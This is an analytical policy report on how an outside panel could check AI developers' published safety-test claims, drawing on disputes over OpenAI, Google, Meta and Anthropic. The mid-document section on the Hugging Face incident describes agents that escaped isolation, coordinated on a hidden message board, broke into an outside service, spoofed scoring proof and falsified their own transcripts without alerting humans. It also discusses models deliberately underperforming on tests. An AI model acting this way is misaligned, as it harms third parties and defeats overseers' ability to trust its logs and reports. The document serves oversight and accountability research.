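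This was mainly an accusation of a broken commitment. The closest OpenAI came to misreporting was saying in the system card's introduction that the High rating meant "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who stopped there would assume that all the safeguards were in place, but OpenAI disclosed the gap later in the same document, and its critics relied on that disclosure. Mowshowitz believes that OpenAI broke the law, but he concedes that a penalty would punish the company for making a good commitment and admitting that it had not met it.

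### Had OpenAI's models reached the Critical level?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Several safety specialists said the models must therefore have reached Critical, the higher danger level in OpenAI's framework (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). The accusation was serious because OpenAI had pledged in the framework to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

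A model has Critical cyber capability under the framework if it meets either of two definitions. One requires that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The break-in did not prove that the models could do this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought they had reached the threshold, but he acknowledged that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. The definition might, for example, require an attack that takes control of the core of an operating system.

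The other definition fits better. It covers a model that, given only a general goal, can devise a novel attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. According to Johnston, the models worked independently over a weekend and tried several ways into Hugging Face. Someone would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was novel, and OpenAI's table doesn't define "hardened" or "novel".

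OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the standard, but it promised a technical report. In that report, published in August, OpenAI said the main cause was a research model that it used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards. That month it also announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. If so, OpenAI had presumably not placed the July research model at that level, and it is unclear whether it ever formally assessed that model against the definition.

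Public authorities have concentrated on the break-in. In August, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He sued in November, and the case may eventually lead a court to consider the framework, but it is only weeks old.

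A panel on misreporting would have had trouble accepting this complaint because it mainly concerned an internal research model, which may have had no published test results to challenge. The panel could have examined OpenAI's published rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had treated as High and which also took part in the break-in. To go further, it would have needed rules covering statements about unreleased models or a developer's silence about them.

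Johnston also saw the break-in as support for his February complaint, since the models involved could clearly act on their own for long periods. He had good reason to ask what safeguards OpenAI had in place by July. But the behaviour of newer models is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise to governments. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, the company's name for a short report of this kind. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports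 that Google published a six-page card three weeks later. A longer report appeared in late June.

The lawmakers, whose letter the campaign group PauseAI published, called this a "failure to honour" the promise. They complained that the model card had no substantive detail about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether Britain's AISI had been involved. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and said that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

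Nobody disputed the dates. Google had called the March release a "preview" and had said in May that a detailed report would come with the final version, so the dispute was partly over whether letting the public use a preview counts as deploying a model. The lawmakers apparently recognized this problem, because they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access and to publish future reports on a set timetable. OpenAI had relied on a different definition earlier that year, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model".

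The governments that hosted the summit could have said how they interpreted the promise, but nobody had the job of ruling on complaints. The dispute ended with Google's denial. The report's lack of detail may matter more than its delay, since even a report published on time can tell readers very little. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief.

### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

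The best-known dispute about Llama 4 was about the model's quality, not its safety. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417 for a version called Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The rating put Maverick in second place, but the model tested was an experimental version that Meta had adjusted for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it had not completely hidden the difference.

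Within days, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted a customised model, and that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy was not what LMArena expected from developers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could read the answers, changed its rules, and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

Some critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on questions from other tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied this. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests to get better scores. His remarks support the complaint about switching versions but do not show that Meta trained the model on test questions. An outsider could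 check that properly only with access to the training data.

This is the only one of the four disputes in which an outside body reached a public conclusion on the main complaint. LMArena could do so quickly because it already had the answers and votes and needed no cooperation from Meta. But it was not a neutral judge, because its own rules had failed to prevent the problem and the episode threatened its reputation too.

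### Broken commitments and misreported tests

The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint was part of a longer effort to hold developers to their promises. By February 2025 the Midas Project was rating companies on whether they had kept their commitments from the 2024 summit. It now also runs the Watchtower website, which records apparent violations and changes to companies' safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes its main cases. The Midas Project cannot judge these cases itself because it makes the accusations.

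Many of its cases do not involve a misreported test. For example, xAI promised in its framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This complaint depends on that figure being accurate, so a panel on misreporting would have nothing to correct. The Midas Project later argued that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, may have broken California law by failing to publish required safety information, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

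Watchdogs also make mistakes. Gallagher writes that a later xAI model had an "honesty rate of 49%", just below the limit. But the limit applies to lying, so she presumably means that the model lied 49 per cent of the time. A panel would need to check the accuser's numbers as carefully as the developer's.

One of the Midas Project's cases is closer to misreporting. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week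 after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on this new model from the start. If she is right, Google referred people to tests of a different model from the one they were using. Her inference is plausible, but only Google's records could confirm it.

Developers have also been criticised for openly changing their commitments. The AI Safety Index is a periodic report in which outside reviewers grade developers. The July 2026 reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". They may be the closest equivalent to an expert panel on developers' conduct, but they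 grade general practice and do not hear individual accusations.

Still, commitments affect the temptation to misreport. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Dropping a promise to pause removes that pressure, but it also removes the protection the promise gave.

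### What a panel could have settled

Each dispute contains several questions, and a panel would have been useful for some more than others.

| Question | Kind | Could a panel have settled it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI's framework require misalignment safeguards whether or not the model was autonomous? | Meaning | It could have given a reasoned reading from the published text. |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex lack long-range autonomy? | Fact | Probably not, but it could have said whether OpenAI's evidence was good enough. |
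| Had the July research model reached Critical? | Fact and meaning | Perhaps, with the logs and an agreed reading of "hardened" and "novel". |
| Was Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late? | Timing and meaning | Only after deciding whether a preview counts as deployment and when a report was due. |
| Did AISI test Gemini 2.5 Pro? | Fact | Yes, if Google or AISI had agreed to answer. |
| Which version of Maverick earned the rating? | Fact | Yes, and LMArena did so itself. |
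| Did Meta train Llama 4 on test questions? | Fact | Only with access to the training data. |

Questions of meaning are the easiest for a panel to judge because it can read a published framework without access to confidential records. It could ask how an informed reader would have understood the words when the developer published them, and give little weight to an intention the company revealed only later. Courts sometimes treat contracts similarly, reading an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. A developer that lost could rewrite the disputed passage, as OpenAI has already said it will do, and the panel's reading would then apply only to past releases.

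A panel would be more useful here if developers could consult it before a release. OpenAI knew that its wording was a problem by the time it published the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, and could have asked for an outside review of it first. But the panel would have had to answer within days. A ruling in July would have been too late to affect the model's February release, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6 Sol by then.

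Disputes about timing could be avoided mainly by wording promises more precisely. A panel would have little to decide if a developer had promised to publish a report "no later than the day the public gets access, including to a preview". Most factual disputes would depend on the developer's own records. Meta's leaderboard result was unusual because an outsider already held the evidence.

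## How could a panel find out what a developer's tests really showed?

A panel would have to trace a published claim back to the test runs behind it, then repeat some of those runs. Repeating runs would not be enough on its own, because it would show what the model does now rather than what the developer knew when it published. Nobody appears to have done all of this for a disputed safety test. The best-documented trial of similar methods came in the summer of 2026, when three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI working out how its models had broken into Hugging Face.

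Suppose a system card contains this sentence: "The model completed our simulated attack on a company network in 12 of 100 runs, below our threshold of 20 per cent." A former contractor tells the panel that the developer had seen much higher scores.

### The claim and the records

The panel starts by copying the exact sentence in dispute, with the date and version of the system card, because developers edit these documents after release. Two days after publishing the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rewrote its description of one safeguard, because it had replaced the safeguard, and deleted a footnote that no longer applied. Someone who read only the new text might dismiss a fair complaint about the old one. The panel also asks both sides what the sentence means, for example whether a "run" is a single attempt and whether "completed" covers every stage of the attack.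 These steps keep the two sides from arguing about different claims, but they don't prove anything about the test.

Next, the panel asks the developer to stop deleting relevant records and to copy them at once. The developer can also send the panel a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. If the files still produce the same codes a month later, nobody has changed them since the panel received the codes, though someone could have changed them before that.

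The panel then requests the tested version of the model, the prompts, the tools, the limits on time and attempts, the scoring program, the log of every run, and the drafts of the system card. The runs that the developer left out matter most, but they're also the hardest to obtain, since a developer that wants to hide a run won't volunteer its log.

The panel can look for unreported runs by comparing the logs a developer supplies with the company's computing records. If the records list 340 jobs for a test and the developer has supplied 100 logs, the panel can ask about the other 240. Many may have crashed or been trial runs while engineers debugged the test. An unexplained gap suggests that more runs took place, but it doesn't show what they scored or whether the people who wrote the system card had seen the results. Drafts and internal messages can help answer those questions. If an early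 draft gave a score of 31 per cent and the published score was lower, at least one writer had seen the higher score, and the panel can ask why it was removed.

### Recomputing the score

Recounting the successes is easy and shows whether the published number matches the logs, but the number may still not mean what readers think it means. In some hacking exercises, for example, nobody can succeed by the intended route. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were attempting a set of exercises called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face, and that ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible in this way. If 35 of the 100 runs in the example had such targets, the model would have succeeded in 12 of the 65 runs where it had a chance, or 18 per cent.

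A recorded success can also be false. OpenAI's models worked out how to generate the text that counts as proof of a successful attack without carrying out the attack. They believed the scoring program would check how they had got the text, so they didn't submit it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the trick would have worked. A panel therefore has to read at least some of the runs recorded as successes from start to finish.

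Sometimes the scoring rule matters more than the arithmetic. When outsiders tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters blocked many science questions, and testers could have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer those instead. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 at 93 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions when the older model answered the blocked ones. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 56 per cent when Vals AI counted every blocked question as a failure. Both scores are correct. A panel should use the rule that the developer published, and then say how much the score changes under other reasonable rules.

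### Twelve successes against twenty-four

Suppose the logs do contain 12 successes. The panel then obtains the model, runs the test another 100 times and counts 24, twice the published score. It can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the model's true success rate were the same both times. The best estimate of that rate is 36 successes in 200 runs, or 18 per cent. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 5.4 percentage points, so the observed difference of 12 points is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3 times in 100 (p ≈ 0.03), which makes the difference statistically significant by the usual 5 per cent convention.

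This is weaker evidence against the developer than it seems. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 22.5 percentage points, so the true gap may be small. The rerun also doesn't show that the model is above the 20 per cent threshold, since 24 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 17 to 33 per cent.

The small p-value is also evidence only against chance, and different elicitation could easily explain the gap. Giving the model two attempts per run instead of one, and counting the run as a success if either attempt succeeds, would raise an expected score of 12 per cent to nearly 23. A clearer prompt or a longer time limit might have a similar effect. The set-up can change a model's behaviour even more. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran in the set-up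 it uses for ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The panel should run the test twice, once with the developer's settings and once with the strongest settings it can devise. Suppose the developer published a score of 12. If the model scores about 12 under the developer's settings and 24 under the panel's, the published score was accurate, and the remaining dispute is over whether the developer described its effort honestly. If the model scores 24 under the developer's own settings, the panel should check that it has the same version of the model before it suspects anyone of misreporting.

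The calculation also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, and they may not be. Suppose they consist of 5 attempts at each of 20 exercises, and the panel writes 20 new exercises for its rerun. If half of the variation in success comes from some exercises being easier than others, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Then z falls to about 1.3 and p rises to about 0.2, which is little evidence of a real difference. A panel that reuses the developer's exercises can compare the results exercise by exercise and largely avoid this problem.

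Checking many results creates false alarms. If the panel reruns 20 honestly reported results from a system card, each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck, so the panel should expect about one false alarm. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, if the comparisons are independent. A critic with a large computing budget could rerun every result in a system card and complain only about the worst, so the panel should ask complainants how many results they tried to repeat. It could require a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, before treating any of the 20 results as significant, and the gap between 12 and 24 would fall well short of that standard. Or it could repeat the suspicious test with several hundred new runs, since a gap that arose by luck will usually shrink.

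A panel can also miss a real discrepancy. If the true rates were 12 and 24 per cent, two sets of 100 runs would show a significant difference only about 60 per cent of the time. Even a rerun that matched the published score exactly would not show whether the developer had left out other runs.

### Interviews and the provisional findings

Interviews work best after the panel has read the documents, because it can then ask about particular runs and drafts. Staff can explain why they dropped a run, who chose the number for the system card, and where else to look. Their estimates are less useful. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).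 METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. An employee's statement that nobody meant to mislead readers is also weak evidence, and a message the same employee wrote before the dispute began is usually better.

Finally, the panel sends its provisional findings to the developer and the complainant. The developer may be able to show that the panel misread a log, which is much better to learn before publication. But errors may remain even if the developer finds none, and its comments can also soften a report. After OpenAI commented on drafts of the Hugging Face report, the researchers corrected mistakes but also changed the report's emphasis and tone. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted that their awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgement calls. A panel could publish a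 list of the substantive changes it made after the developer saw the draft, so that readers can judge them.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody had asked them whether OpenAI had published a false test result, and checking OpenAI's own report on the break-in was outside their remit. But they had to do much of what a panel would do, establishing facts from a company's internal records while the company was still working out what had happened.

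OpenAI first invited the team for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August. The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent (a copy of a model working on its own task). They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

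OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. The researchers found that one agent had set up a message board in a shared software store, that roughly 1,200 agents used it, and that about 700 of these later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible exercises and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal answers. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. The researchers found no agent that tried to alert a human.

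The team's check for missing evidence is probably the most useful part of the inquiry for a panel. By the second visit, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search that the researchers could inspect. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers linked 99 to an agent in the set.

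A panel could use the same method to look for excluded runs. It would draw a random sample from a record that the developer didn't prepare for the inquiry, such as its computing bills, and try to match each entry to a log.

The extra visits changed the findings a lot. Cotra told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the team had learned about important matters, including how the agents organised themselves, only on its last day at OpenAI. On the third visit, the researchers also discovered that some agents had tampered with their own transcripts. In one case an agent appears to run a command that should print REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked entries like this. The ones the researchers found were all small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler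 ones. A panel that examines tests of hacking ability can't assume that a log is accurate, because the model may have interfered with the system that produced it.

The inquiry's greatest weakness was its reliance on AI analysis. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack had been copies of the same model. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the faked entries. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt wrote that its outputs were often "wrong, overconfident,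 or really hard to understand". METR could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

A panel would probably need AI to help review the test records, since a single system card can rest on thousands of runs. Members could estimate the AI's error rate by checking a random sample of its judgements. If they checked 100 and found no mistakes, the true rate would probably be below 3 per cent. Ideally, the model would come from a company with no stake in the result, although the developer might refuse to give a rival's model access to its records.

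The researchers could not test the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could redact the report. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected that the inquiry covered "a small part" of what happened and left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which he thought probably mattered more. The Decoder reports that METR itself thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

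Outsiders can establish a great deal quickly when a developer cooperates. It's less clear how well this would work for misreporting. The attack left traces outside OpenAI. Hugging Face published its own timeline, and the researchers could check that the transcripts agreed with it about when the agents lost access. A developer that leaves a test result out of a system card may leave no trace outside its own files. OpenAI had also announced the break-in, so it had less reason to hide that it had happened.

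### A published claim that METR checked

In the autumn, METR compared a risk report that Anthropic had published in August with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A panel would have to make this kind of comparison, although METR was not ruling on a complaint.

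Readers have to trust most of what they are told about a developer's tests. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A panel that publishes a finding without its evidence asks the public to trust it instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if people have better reason to trust the panel.

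The same work shows why a panel should be careful when comparing figures. In the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR used Anthropic's own index and got 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed the difference, which could look like an understatement by Anthropic, to having included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

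### What outsiders could not reproduce

Without access like METR's, a critic can often only read what the developer publishes. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary evaluation methods. Others need a very large computing budget, or a configuration of the model that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public API, the interface that lets other people's software use the model.

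A panel could overcome some of these obstacles more easily than others. Anthropic could let it run the internal framework on the company's computers and make the missing configuration available for a few days. If the full test is too expensive, the panel can rerun a random sample of it and accept a wider margin of error. A proprietary method is harder to deal with, because the panel might confirm the score but not be allowed to tell readers how Anthropic obtained it.

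After the American government ordered Anthropic to deny Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign nationals, the company shut both models down for all users, so for a time nobody outside Anthropic could have rerun its tests. Even before that, Mythos 5 was not open to the public, and Fable 5's filters blocked nearly all of Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity, the subjects a panel on dangerous capabilities would care about most. ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days.

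A result that outsiders can't reproduce may still be true. Simula found similar practices in the system cards from OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about how its models compared with others and about test material that had got into the training data. Simula's strongest criticism of how Anthropic presented the models concerned a finding by Britain's AISI that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported the finding, but Simula's researchers thought it had done so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. A panel could examine that complaint without rerunning any tests, by reading the system card and AISI's results.

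### When the evidence runs out

A panel won't be able to settle some cases even if everyone cooperates. If the developer has retired the model, the panel can still use the logs to check the arithmetic and look for omitted runs, but it can't find out whether more effort would have raised the score. If the developer still has the model but not the logs, the panel can measure what the model does now but can't learn what the developer saw.

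Even a few missing logs can prevent a panel from telling whether a model reached a threshold. Suppose the developer in the example actually ran the test 120 times but lost 20 of the logs, and the other 100 show 12 successes. The model's success rate could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if all the lost runs failed, to 27 per cent (32 of 120), if they all succeeded. That range includes the 20 per cent threshold. The panel could narrow the range if it knew that the logs had been lost at random, but it would usually have to rely on the developer's claim that they were.

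A model that recognises tests may deliberately do badly on them. A rerun would give the same low score as the original, and the agreement would look like confirmation. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that the difficulty of this problem depends on the danger being tested. To learn what a criminal could do with a model, evaluators can give themselves advantages the criminal lacks, such as a version without safety training. To learn what a model could do on its own, they need to get it to perform near the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could show that they had. A panel therefore can't reasonably demand that proof from a developer.

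When the evidence doesn't show whether a published claim was misleading, the panel must be able to answer "not established". If it could only uphold or reject complaints, it would sometimes have to condemn a developer on suspicion or let one announce that experts had cleared it. A finding of "not established" can still leave an honest company under suspicion, and it can let a dishonest one escape blame by losing its logs. The panel can reduce both problems by saying exactly what evidence was missing and why. For example, it could explain that a developer deleted old logs on its normal schedule, before anyone complained. If the developer instead deleted them after the panel asked it to keep them, the panel could publish that as a separate finding.

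The panel can also answer only part of the question. It might find that the logs support the published score of 12 in 100 and that the developer described its settings accurately, but that nobody can now establish whether the model could have passed the threshold with a better test.

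## What powers and promises does a panel without legal authority need?

A panel without legal authority has only the powers that developers agree to give it, and it needs that agreement before anyone makes an accusation. Once a developer faces a complaint, it knows what its own records show, and the more damaging they are, the less reason it has to open them. The agreement should also be a contract, because a developer can easily scale back a public pledge, as critics say OpenAI did with its promise of employee-level access for evaluators.

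### What a developer would sign

The agreement has to say which statements the panel may judge. System cards are an obvious case, but blog posts and government briefings are less clear, and without a written list the developer can dispute the panel's jurisdiction for months. The agreement could hold developers to their own documents. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, and the developer would have to set out that intent and scope in its model card. This is fair to the developer, but it lets a company narrow the panel's remit by promising less. A safer clause would cover every factual statement the developer publishes about a dangerous-capability evaluation. It would give complainants a fixed period, perhaps two years, to bring a case, and let the panel decide disputes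 about its jurisdiction.

Record keeping has to start when the developer runs the test. If the duty began only with a complaint, a developer could delete its logs every three months without breaking any promise, and the panel would often have to answer "not established". For as long as complaints are allowed, the developer would keep the logs of all runs (including abandoned ones), the drafts of the system card, and an encrypted copy of the tested model. Storing the logs costs little, since a hundred runs of a million tokens each come to about 400 megabytes of text, at roughly four characters per token.

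If a panel has no right of access, the accused developer chooses what evidence it sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a good default for evaluators who work inside a company. They receive whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and the developer must tell them the reason. A panel could adopt the same rule and publish the developer's reasons for refusing. The paper also recommends that evaluators combine information from internal systems, staff and documents, since each can expose gaps in the others.

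The developer's staff must be free to speak to the panel. The developer would promise not to punish or sue anyone for doing so in good faith, and would release current and former staff and contractors from their confidentiality agreements for that purpose only. They could speak without a company lawyer present. If the developer picks the witnesses, the panel will hear mainly from people who know what the company wants said. Even if the panel picks them, they won't all be candid. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't see.

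The panel needs deadlines because a developer can otherwise avoid scrutiny by stalling until people lose interest in the model. A workable timetable might allow 5 working days to confirm that the records are safe, 10 more to hand them over, 20 for interviews and reruns, and 10 for comments on the draft. The total of 45 working days, or nine weeks, is too slow to influence most releases, but the model will probably still be in use when the panel finishes. The panel could grant extensions, but it should publish the developer's reasons for requesting them.

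Some redaction is unavoidable, since a report on a hacking test might teach people to hack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still be read to include bad test results, since these can cost a company a great deal of money. The agreement should therefore define that category by what the material reveals, such as a training method, and exclude damage to the company's reputation as a reason for redaction. The panel also needs the right to say that a redaction exists and whether it affects the conclusion. An outside lawyer bound to secrecy could settle disagreements within a few days.

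The developer must also give up any veto over publication. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause", which would let a developer block an evaluator's findings if the public still learned the purpose and dates of the work. Such a clause may persuade a nervous company to join a pilot. But in a misreporting case, the developer would use it whenever the panel upheld the complaint, and readers would come to assume that any blocked report was unfavorable without learning what was wrong. The panel should also publish dismissed complaints, because an honest developer signs the agreement partly in the hope of being cleared.

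After the panel reports, the developer would have a fixed time, such as 30 days, to publish a response accepting or rejecting each finding. If it accepts that a system card was misleading, it would correct the card and mark what changed, and the panel should be able to check the correction. Without a correction, readers would continue to download the misleading card even after the panel had published its finding on its website.

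Finally, the developer would agree in advance that the panel may refer a refusal or a serious finding to a regulator or prosecutor. The clause should name the authorities and allow the panel to give them confidential evidence. Otherwise, the panel's promise of secrecy could stop it from telling them what it has seen.

*Who Can Say No?* points out that a contract is least binding in the cases that matter most, because a developer facing a costly decision can withdraw, restructure, or move the work to another country. The panel's agreement can limit the damage by delaying any withdrawal for six months and continuing to cover statements already published. It should also bind any company that takes over the developer's models.

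### What the panel owes in return

A developer takes a risk by opening its files, so the panel's first duty is to keep them confidential. Members could read the most sensitive records on the developer's own computers, under the kind of supervision that evaluators already accept. However, a confidentiality agreement cannot override a court order, and Charnock and colleagues note that board minutes and incident reports may become open to compelled disclosure once a company has shared them. The panel should therefore keep few copies and, where the law allows, warn the developer if someone demands them. It still needs a record of its evidence in case of an appeal. A sealed copy held by a third party would preserve that evidence without the panel having to keep its own copy.

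The developer is entitled to know what it is accused of. The panel would send it the exact sentence in dispute, explain why someone thinks it misleading, and say whether anyone alleges intent to mislead. If the panel finds a different problem, it should send a new notice and give the developer time to answer. Otherwise, a developer could spend weeks defending one number and learn only from the final report that the panel had found fault with another.

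The developer is also entitled to reply. The independent body proposed in *Who Can Say No?* would show the organisation its judgement before publication, then publish the organisation's response beside it, unchanged. That is better than negotiating over wording, because readers can see where the two sides disagree. The complainant also needs a chance to reply, but this is harder when the developer's defence is secret. Cattell and colleagues would have the adjudicator and the developer decide together whether data is too sensitive to share with the person who reported the flaw. If it is, the panel could give the complainant a summary and ask an independent specialist to challenge the evidence on the complainant's behalf.

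Published reasons and a right of appeal protect both sides from a bad panel. Outsiders can use the reasons to check whether the panel treated two companies alike. People who took no part in the original decision should hear appeals, which should be limited to unfair procedure, important new evidence, or a conclusion that the evidence could not support. If an appeal delayed publication indefinitely, every losing developer would have a reason to appeal. The panel could allow ten days for an appeal and then publish, noting any appeal still pending.

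These protections also make a refusal to cooperate more informative, because they leave developers with fewer legitimate reasons to refuse. For illustration, suppose that 30 of every 100 accused developers misreported, and that all 30 would refuse to open their records. If half of the 70 innocent developers also refuse, because they fear for their trade secrets or expect an unfair hearing, then 30 of the 65 refusals, or 46 per cent, come from developers that misreported. If safeguards persuade all but 7 of the innocent developers to cooperate, that share rises to 30 of 37, or 81 per cent.

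### Three designs compared

Cattell and colleagues propose a panel of independent adjudicators for disputed reports of flaws in AI models. They start from how security researchers report software bugs. A researcher tells the vendor privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. If the vendor denies the problem, the researcher can usually do little except go public. This process works badly for AI models because they are expected to make some mistakes, and a handful of bad answers may come from a biased sample. Under the proposal, the developer examines each report first and may reject it because the examples do not support it, because the behaviour is within the model's stated purpose, or because the statistics are weak. Whoever made the report can then appeal to the panel, which may ask the developer for the data behind the rejection. If that data doesn't refute the report,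 the panel can recognise the flaw over the developer's objection.

In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) adopt the idea, calling it an "adjunct panel". They add a public database of confirmed hazards and a central committee that would give each one a tracking number. They would initially staff the panel from the committee, which would bring in expertise quickly but make the two bodies less independent of each other.

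Cattell and colleagues planned to test their process at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes what seems to be that trial, in which 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel drawn from OLMo's own safety programme decided which reports justified changing the model's documentation, and paid for those that did. The trial shows that a developer can judge a large number of reports against its published documents, but it provides much less evidence about whether a developer would accept being overruled by outsiders.

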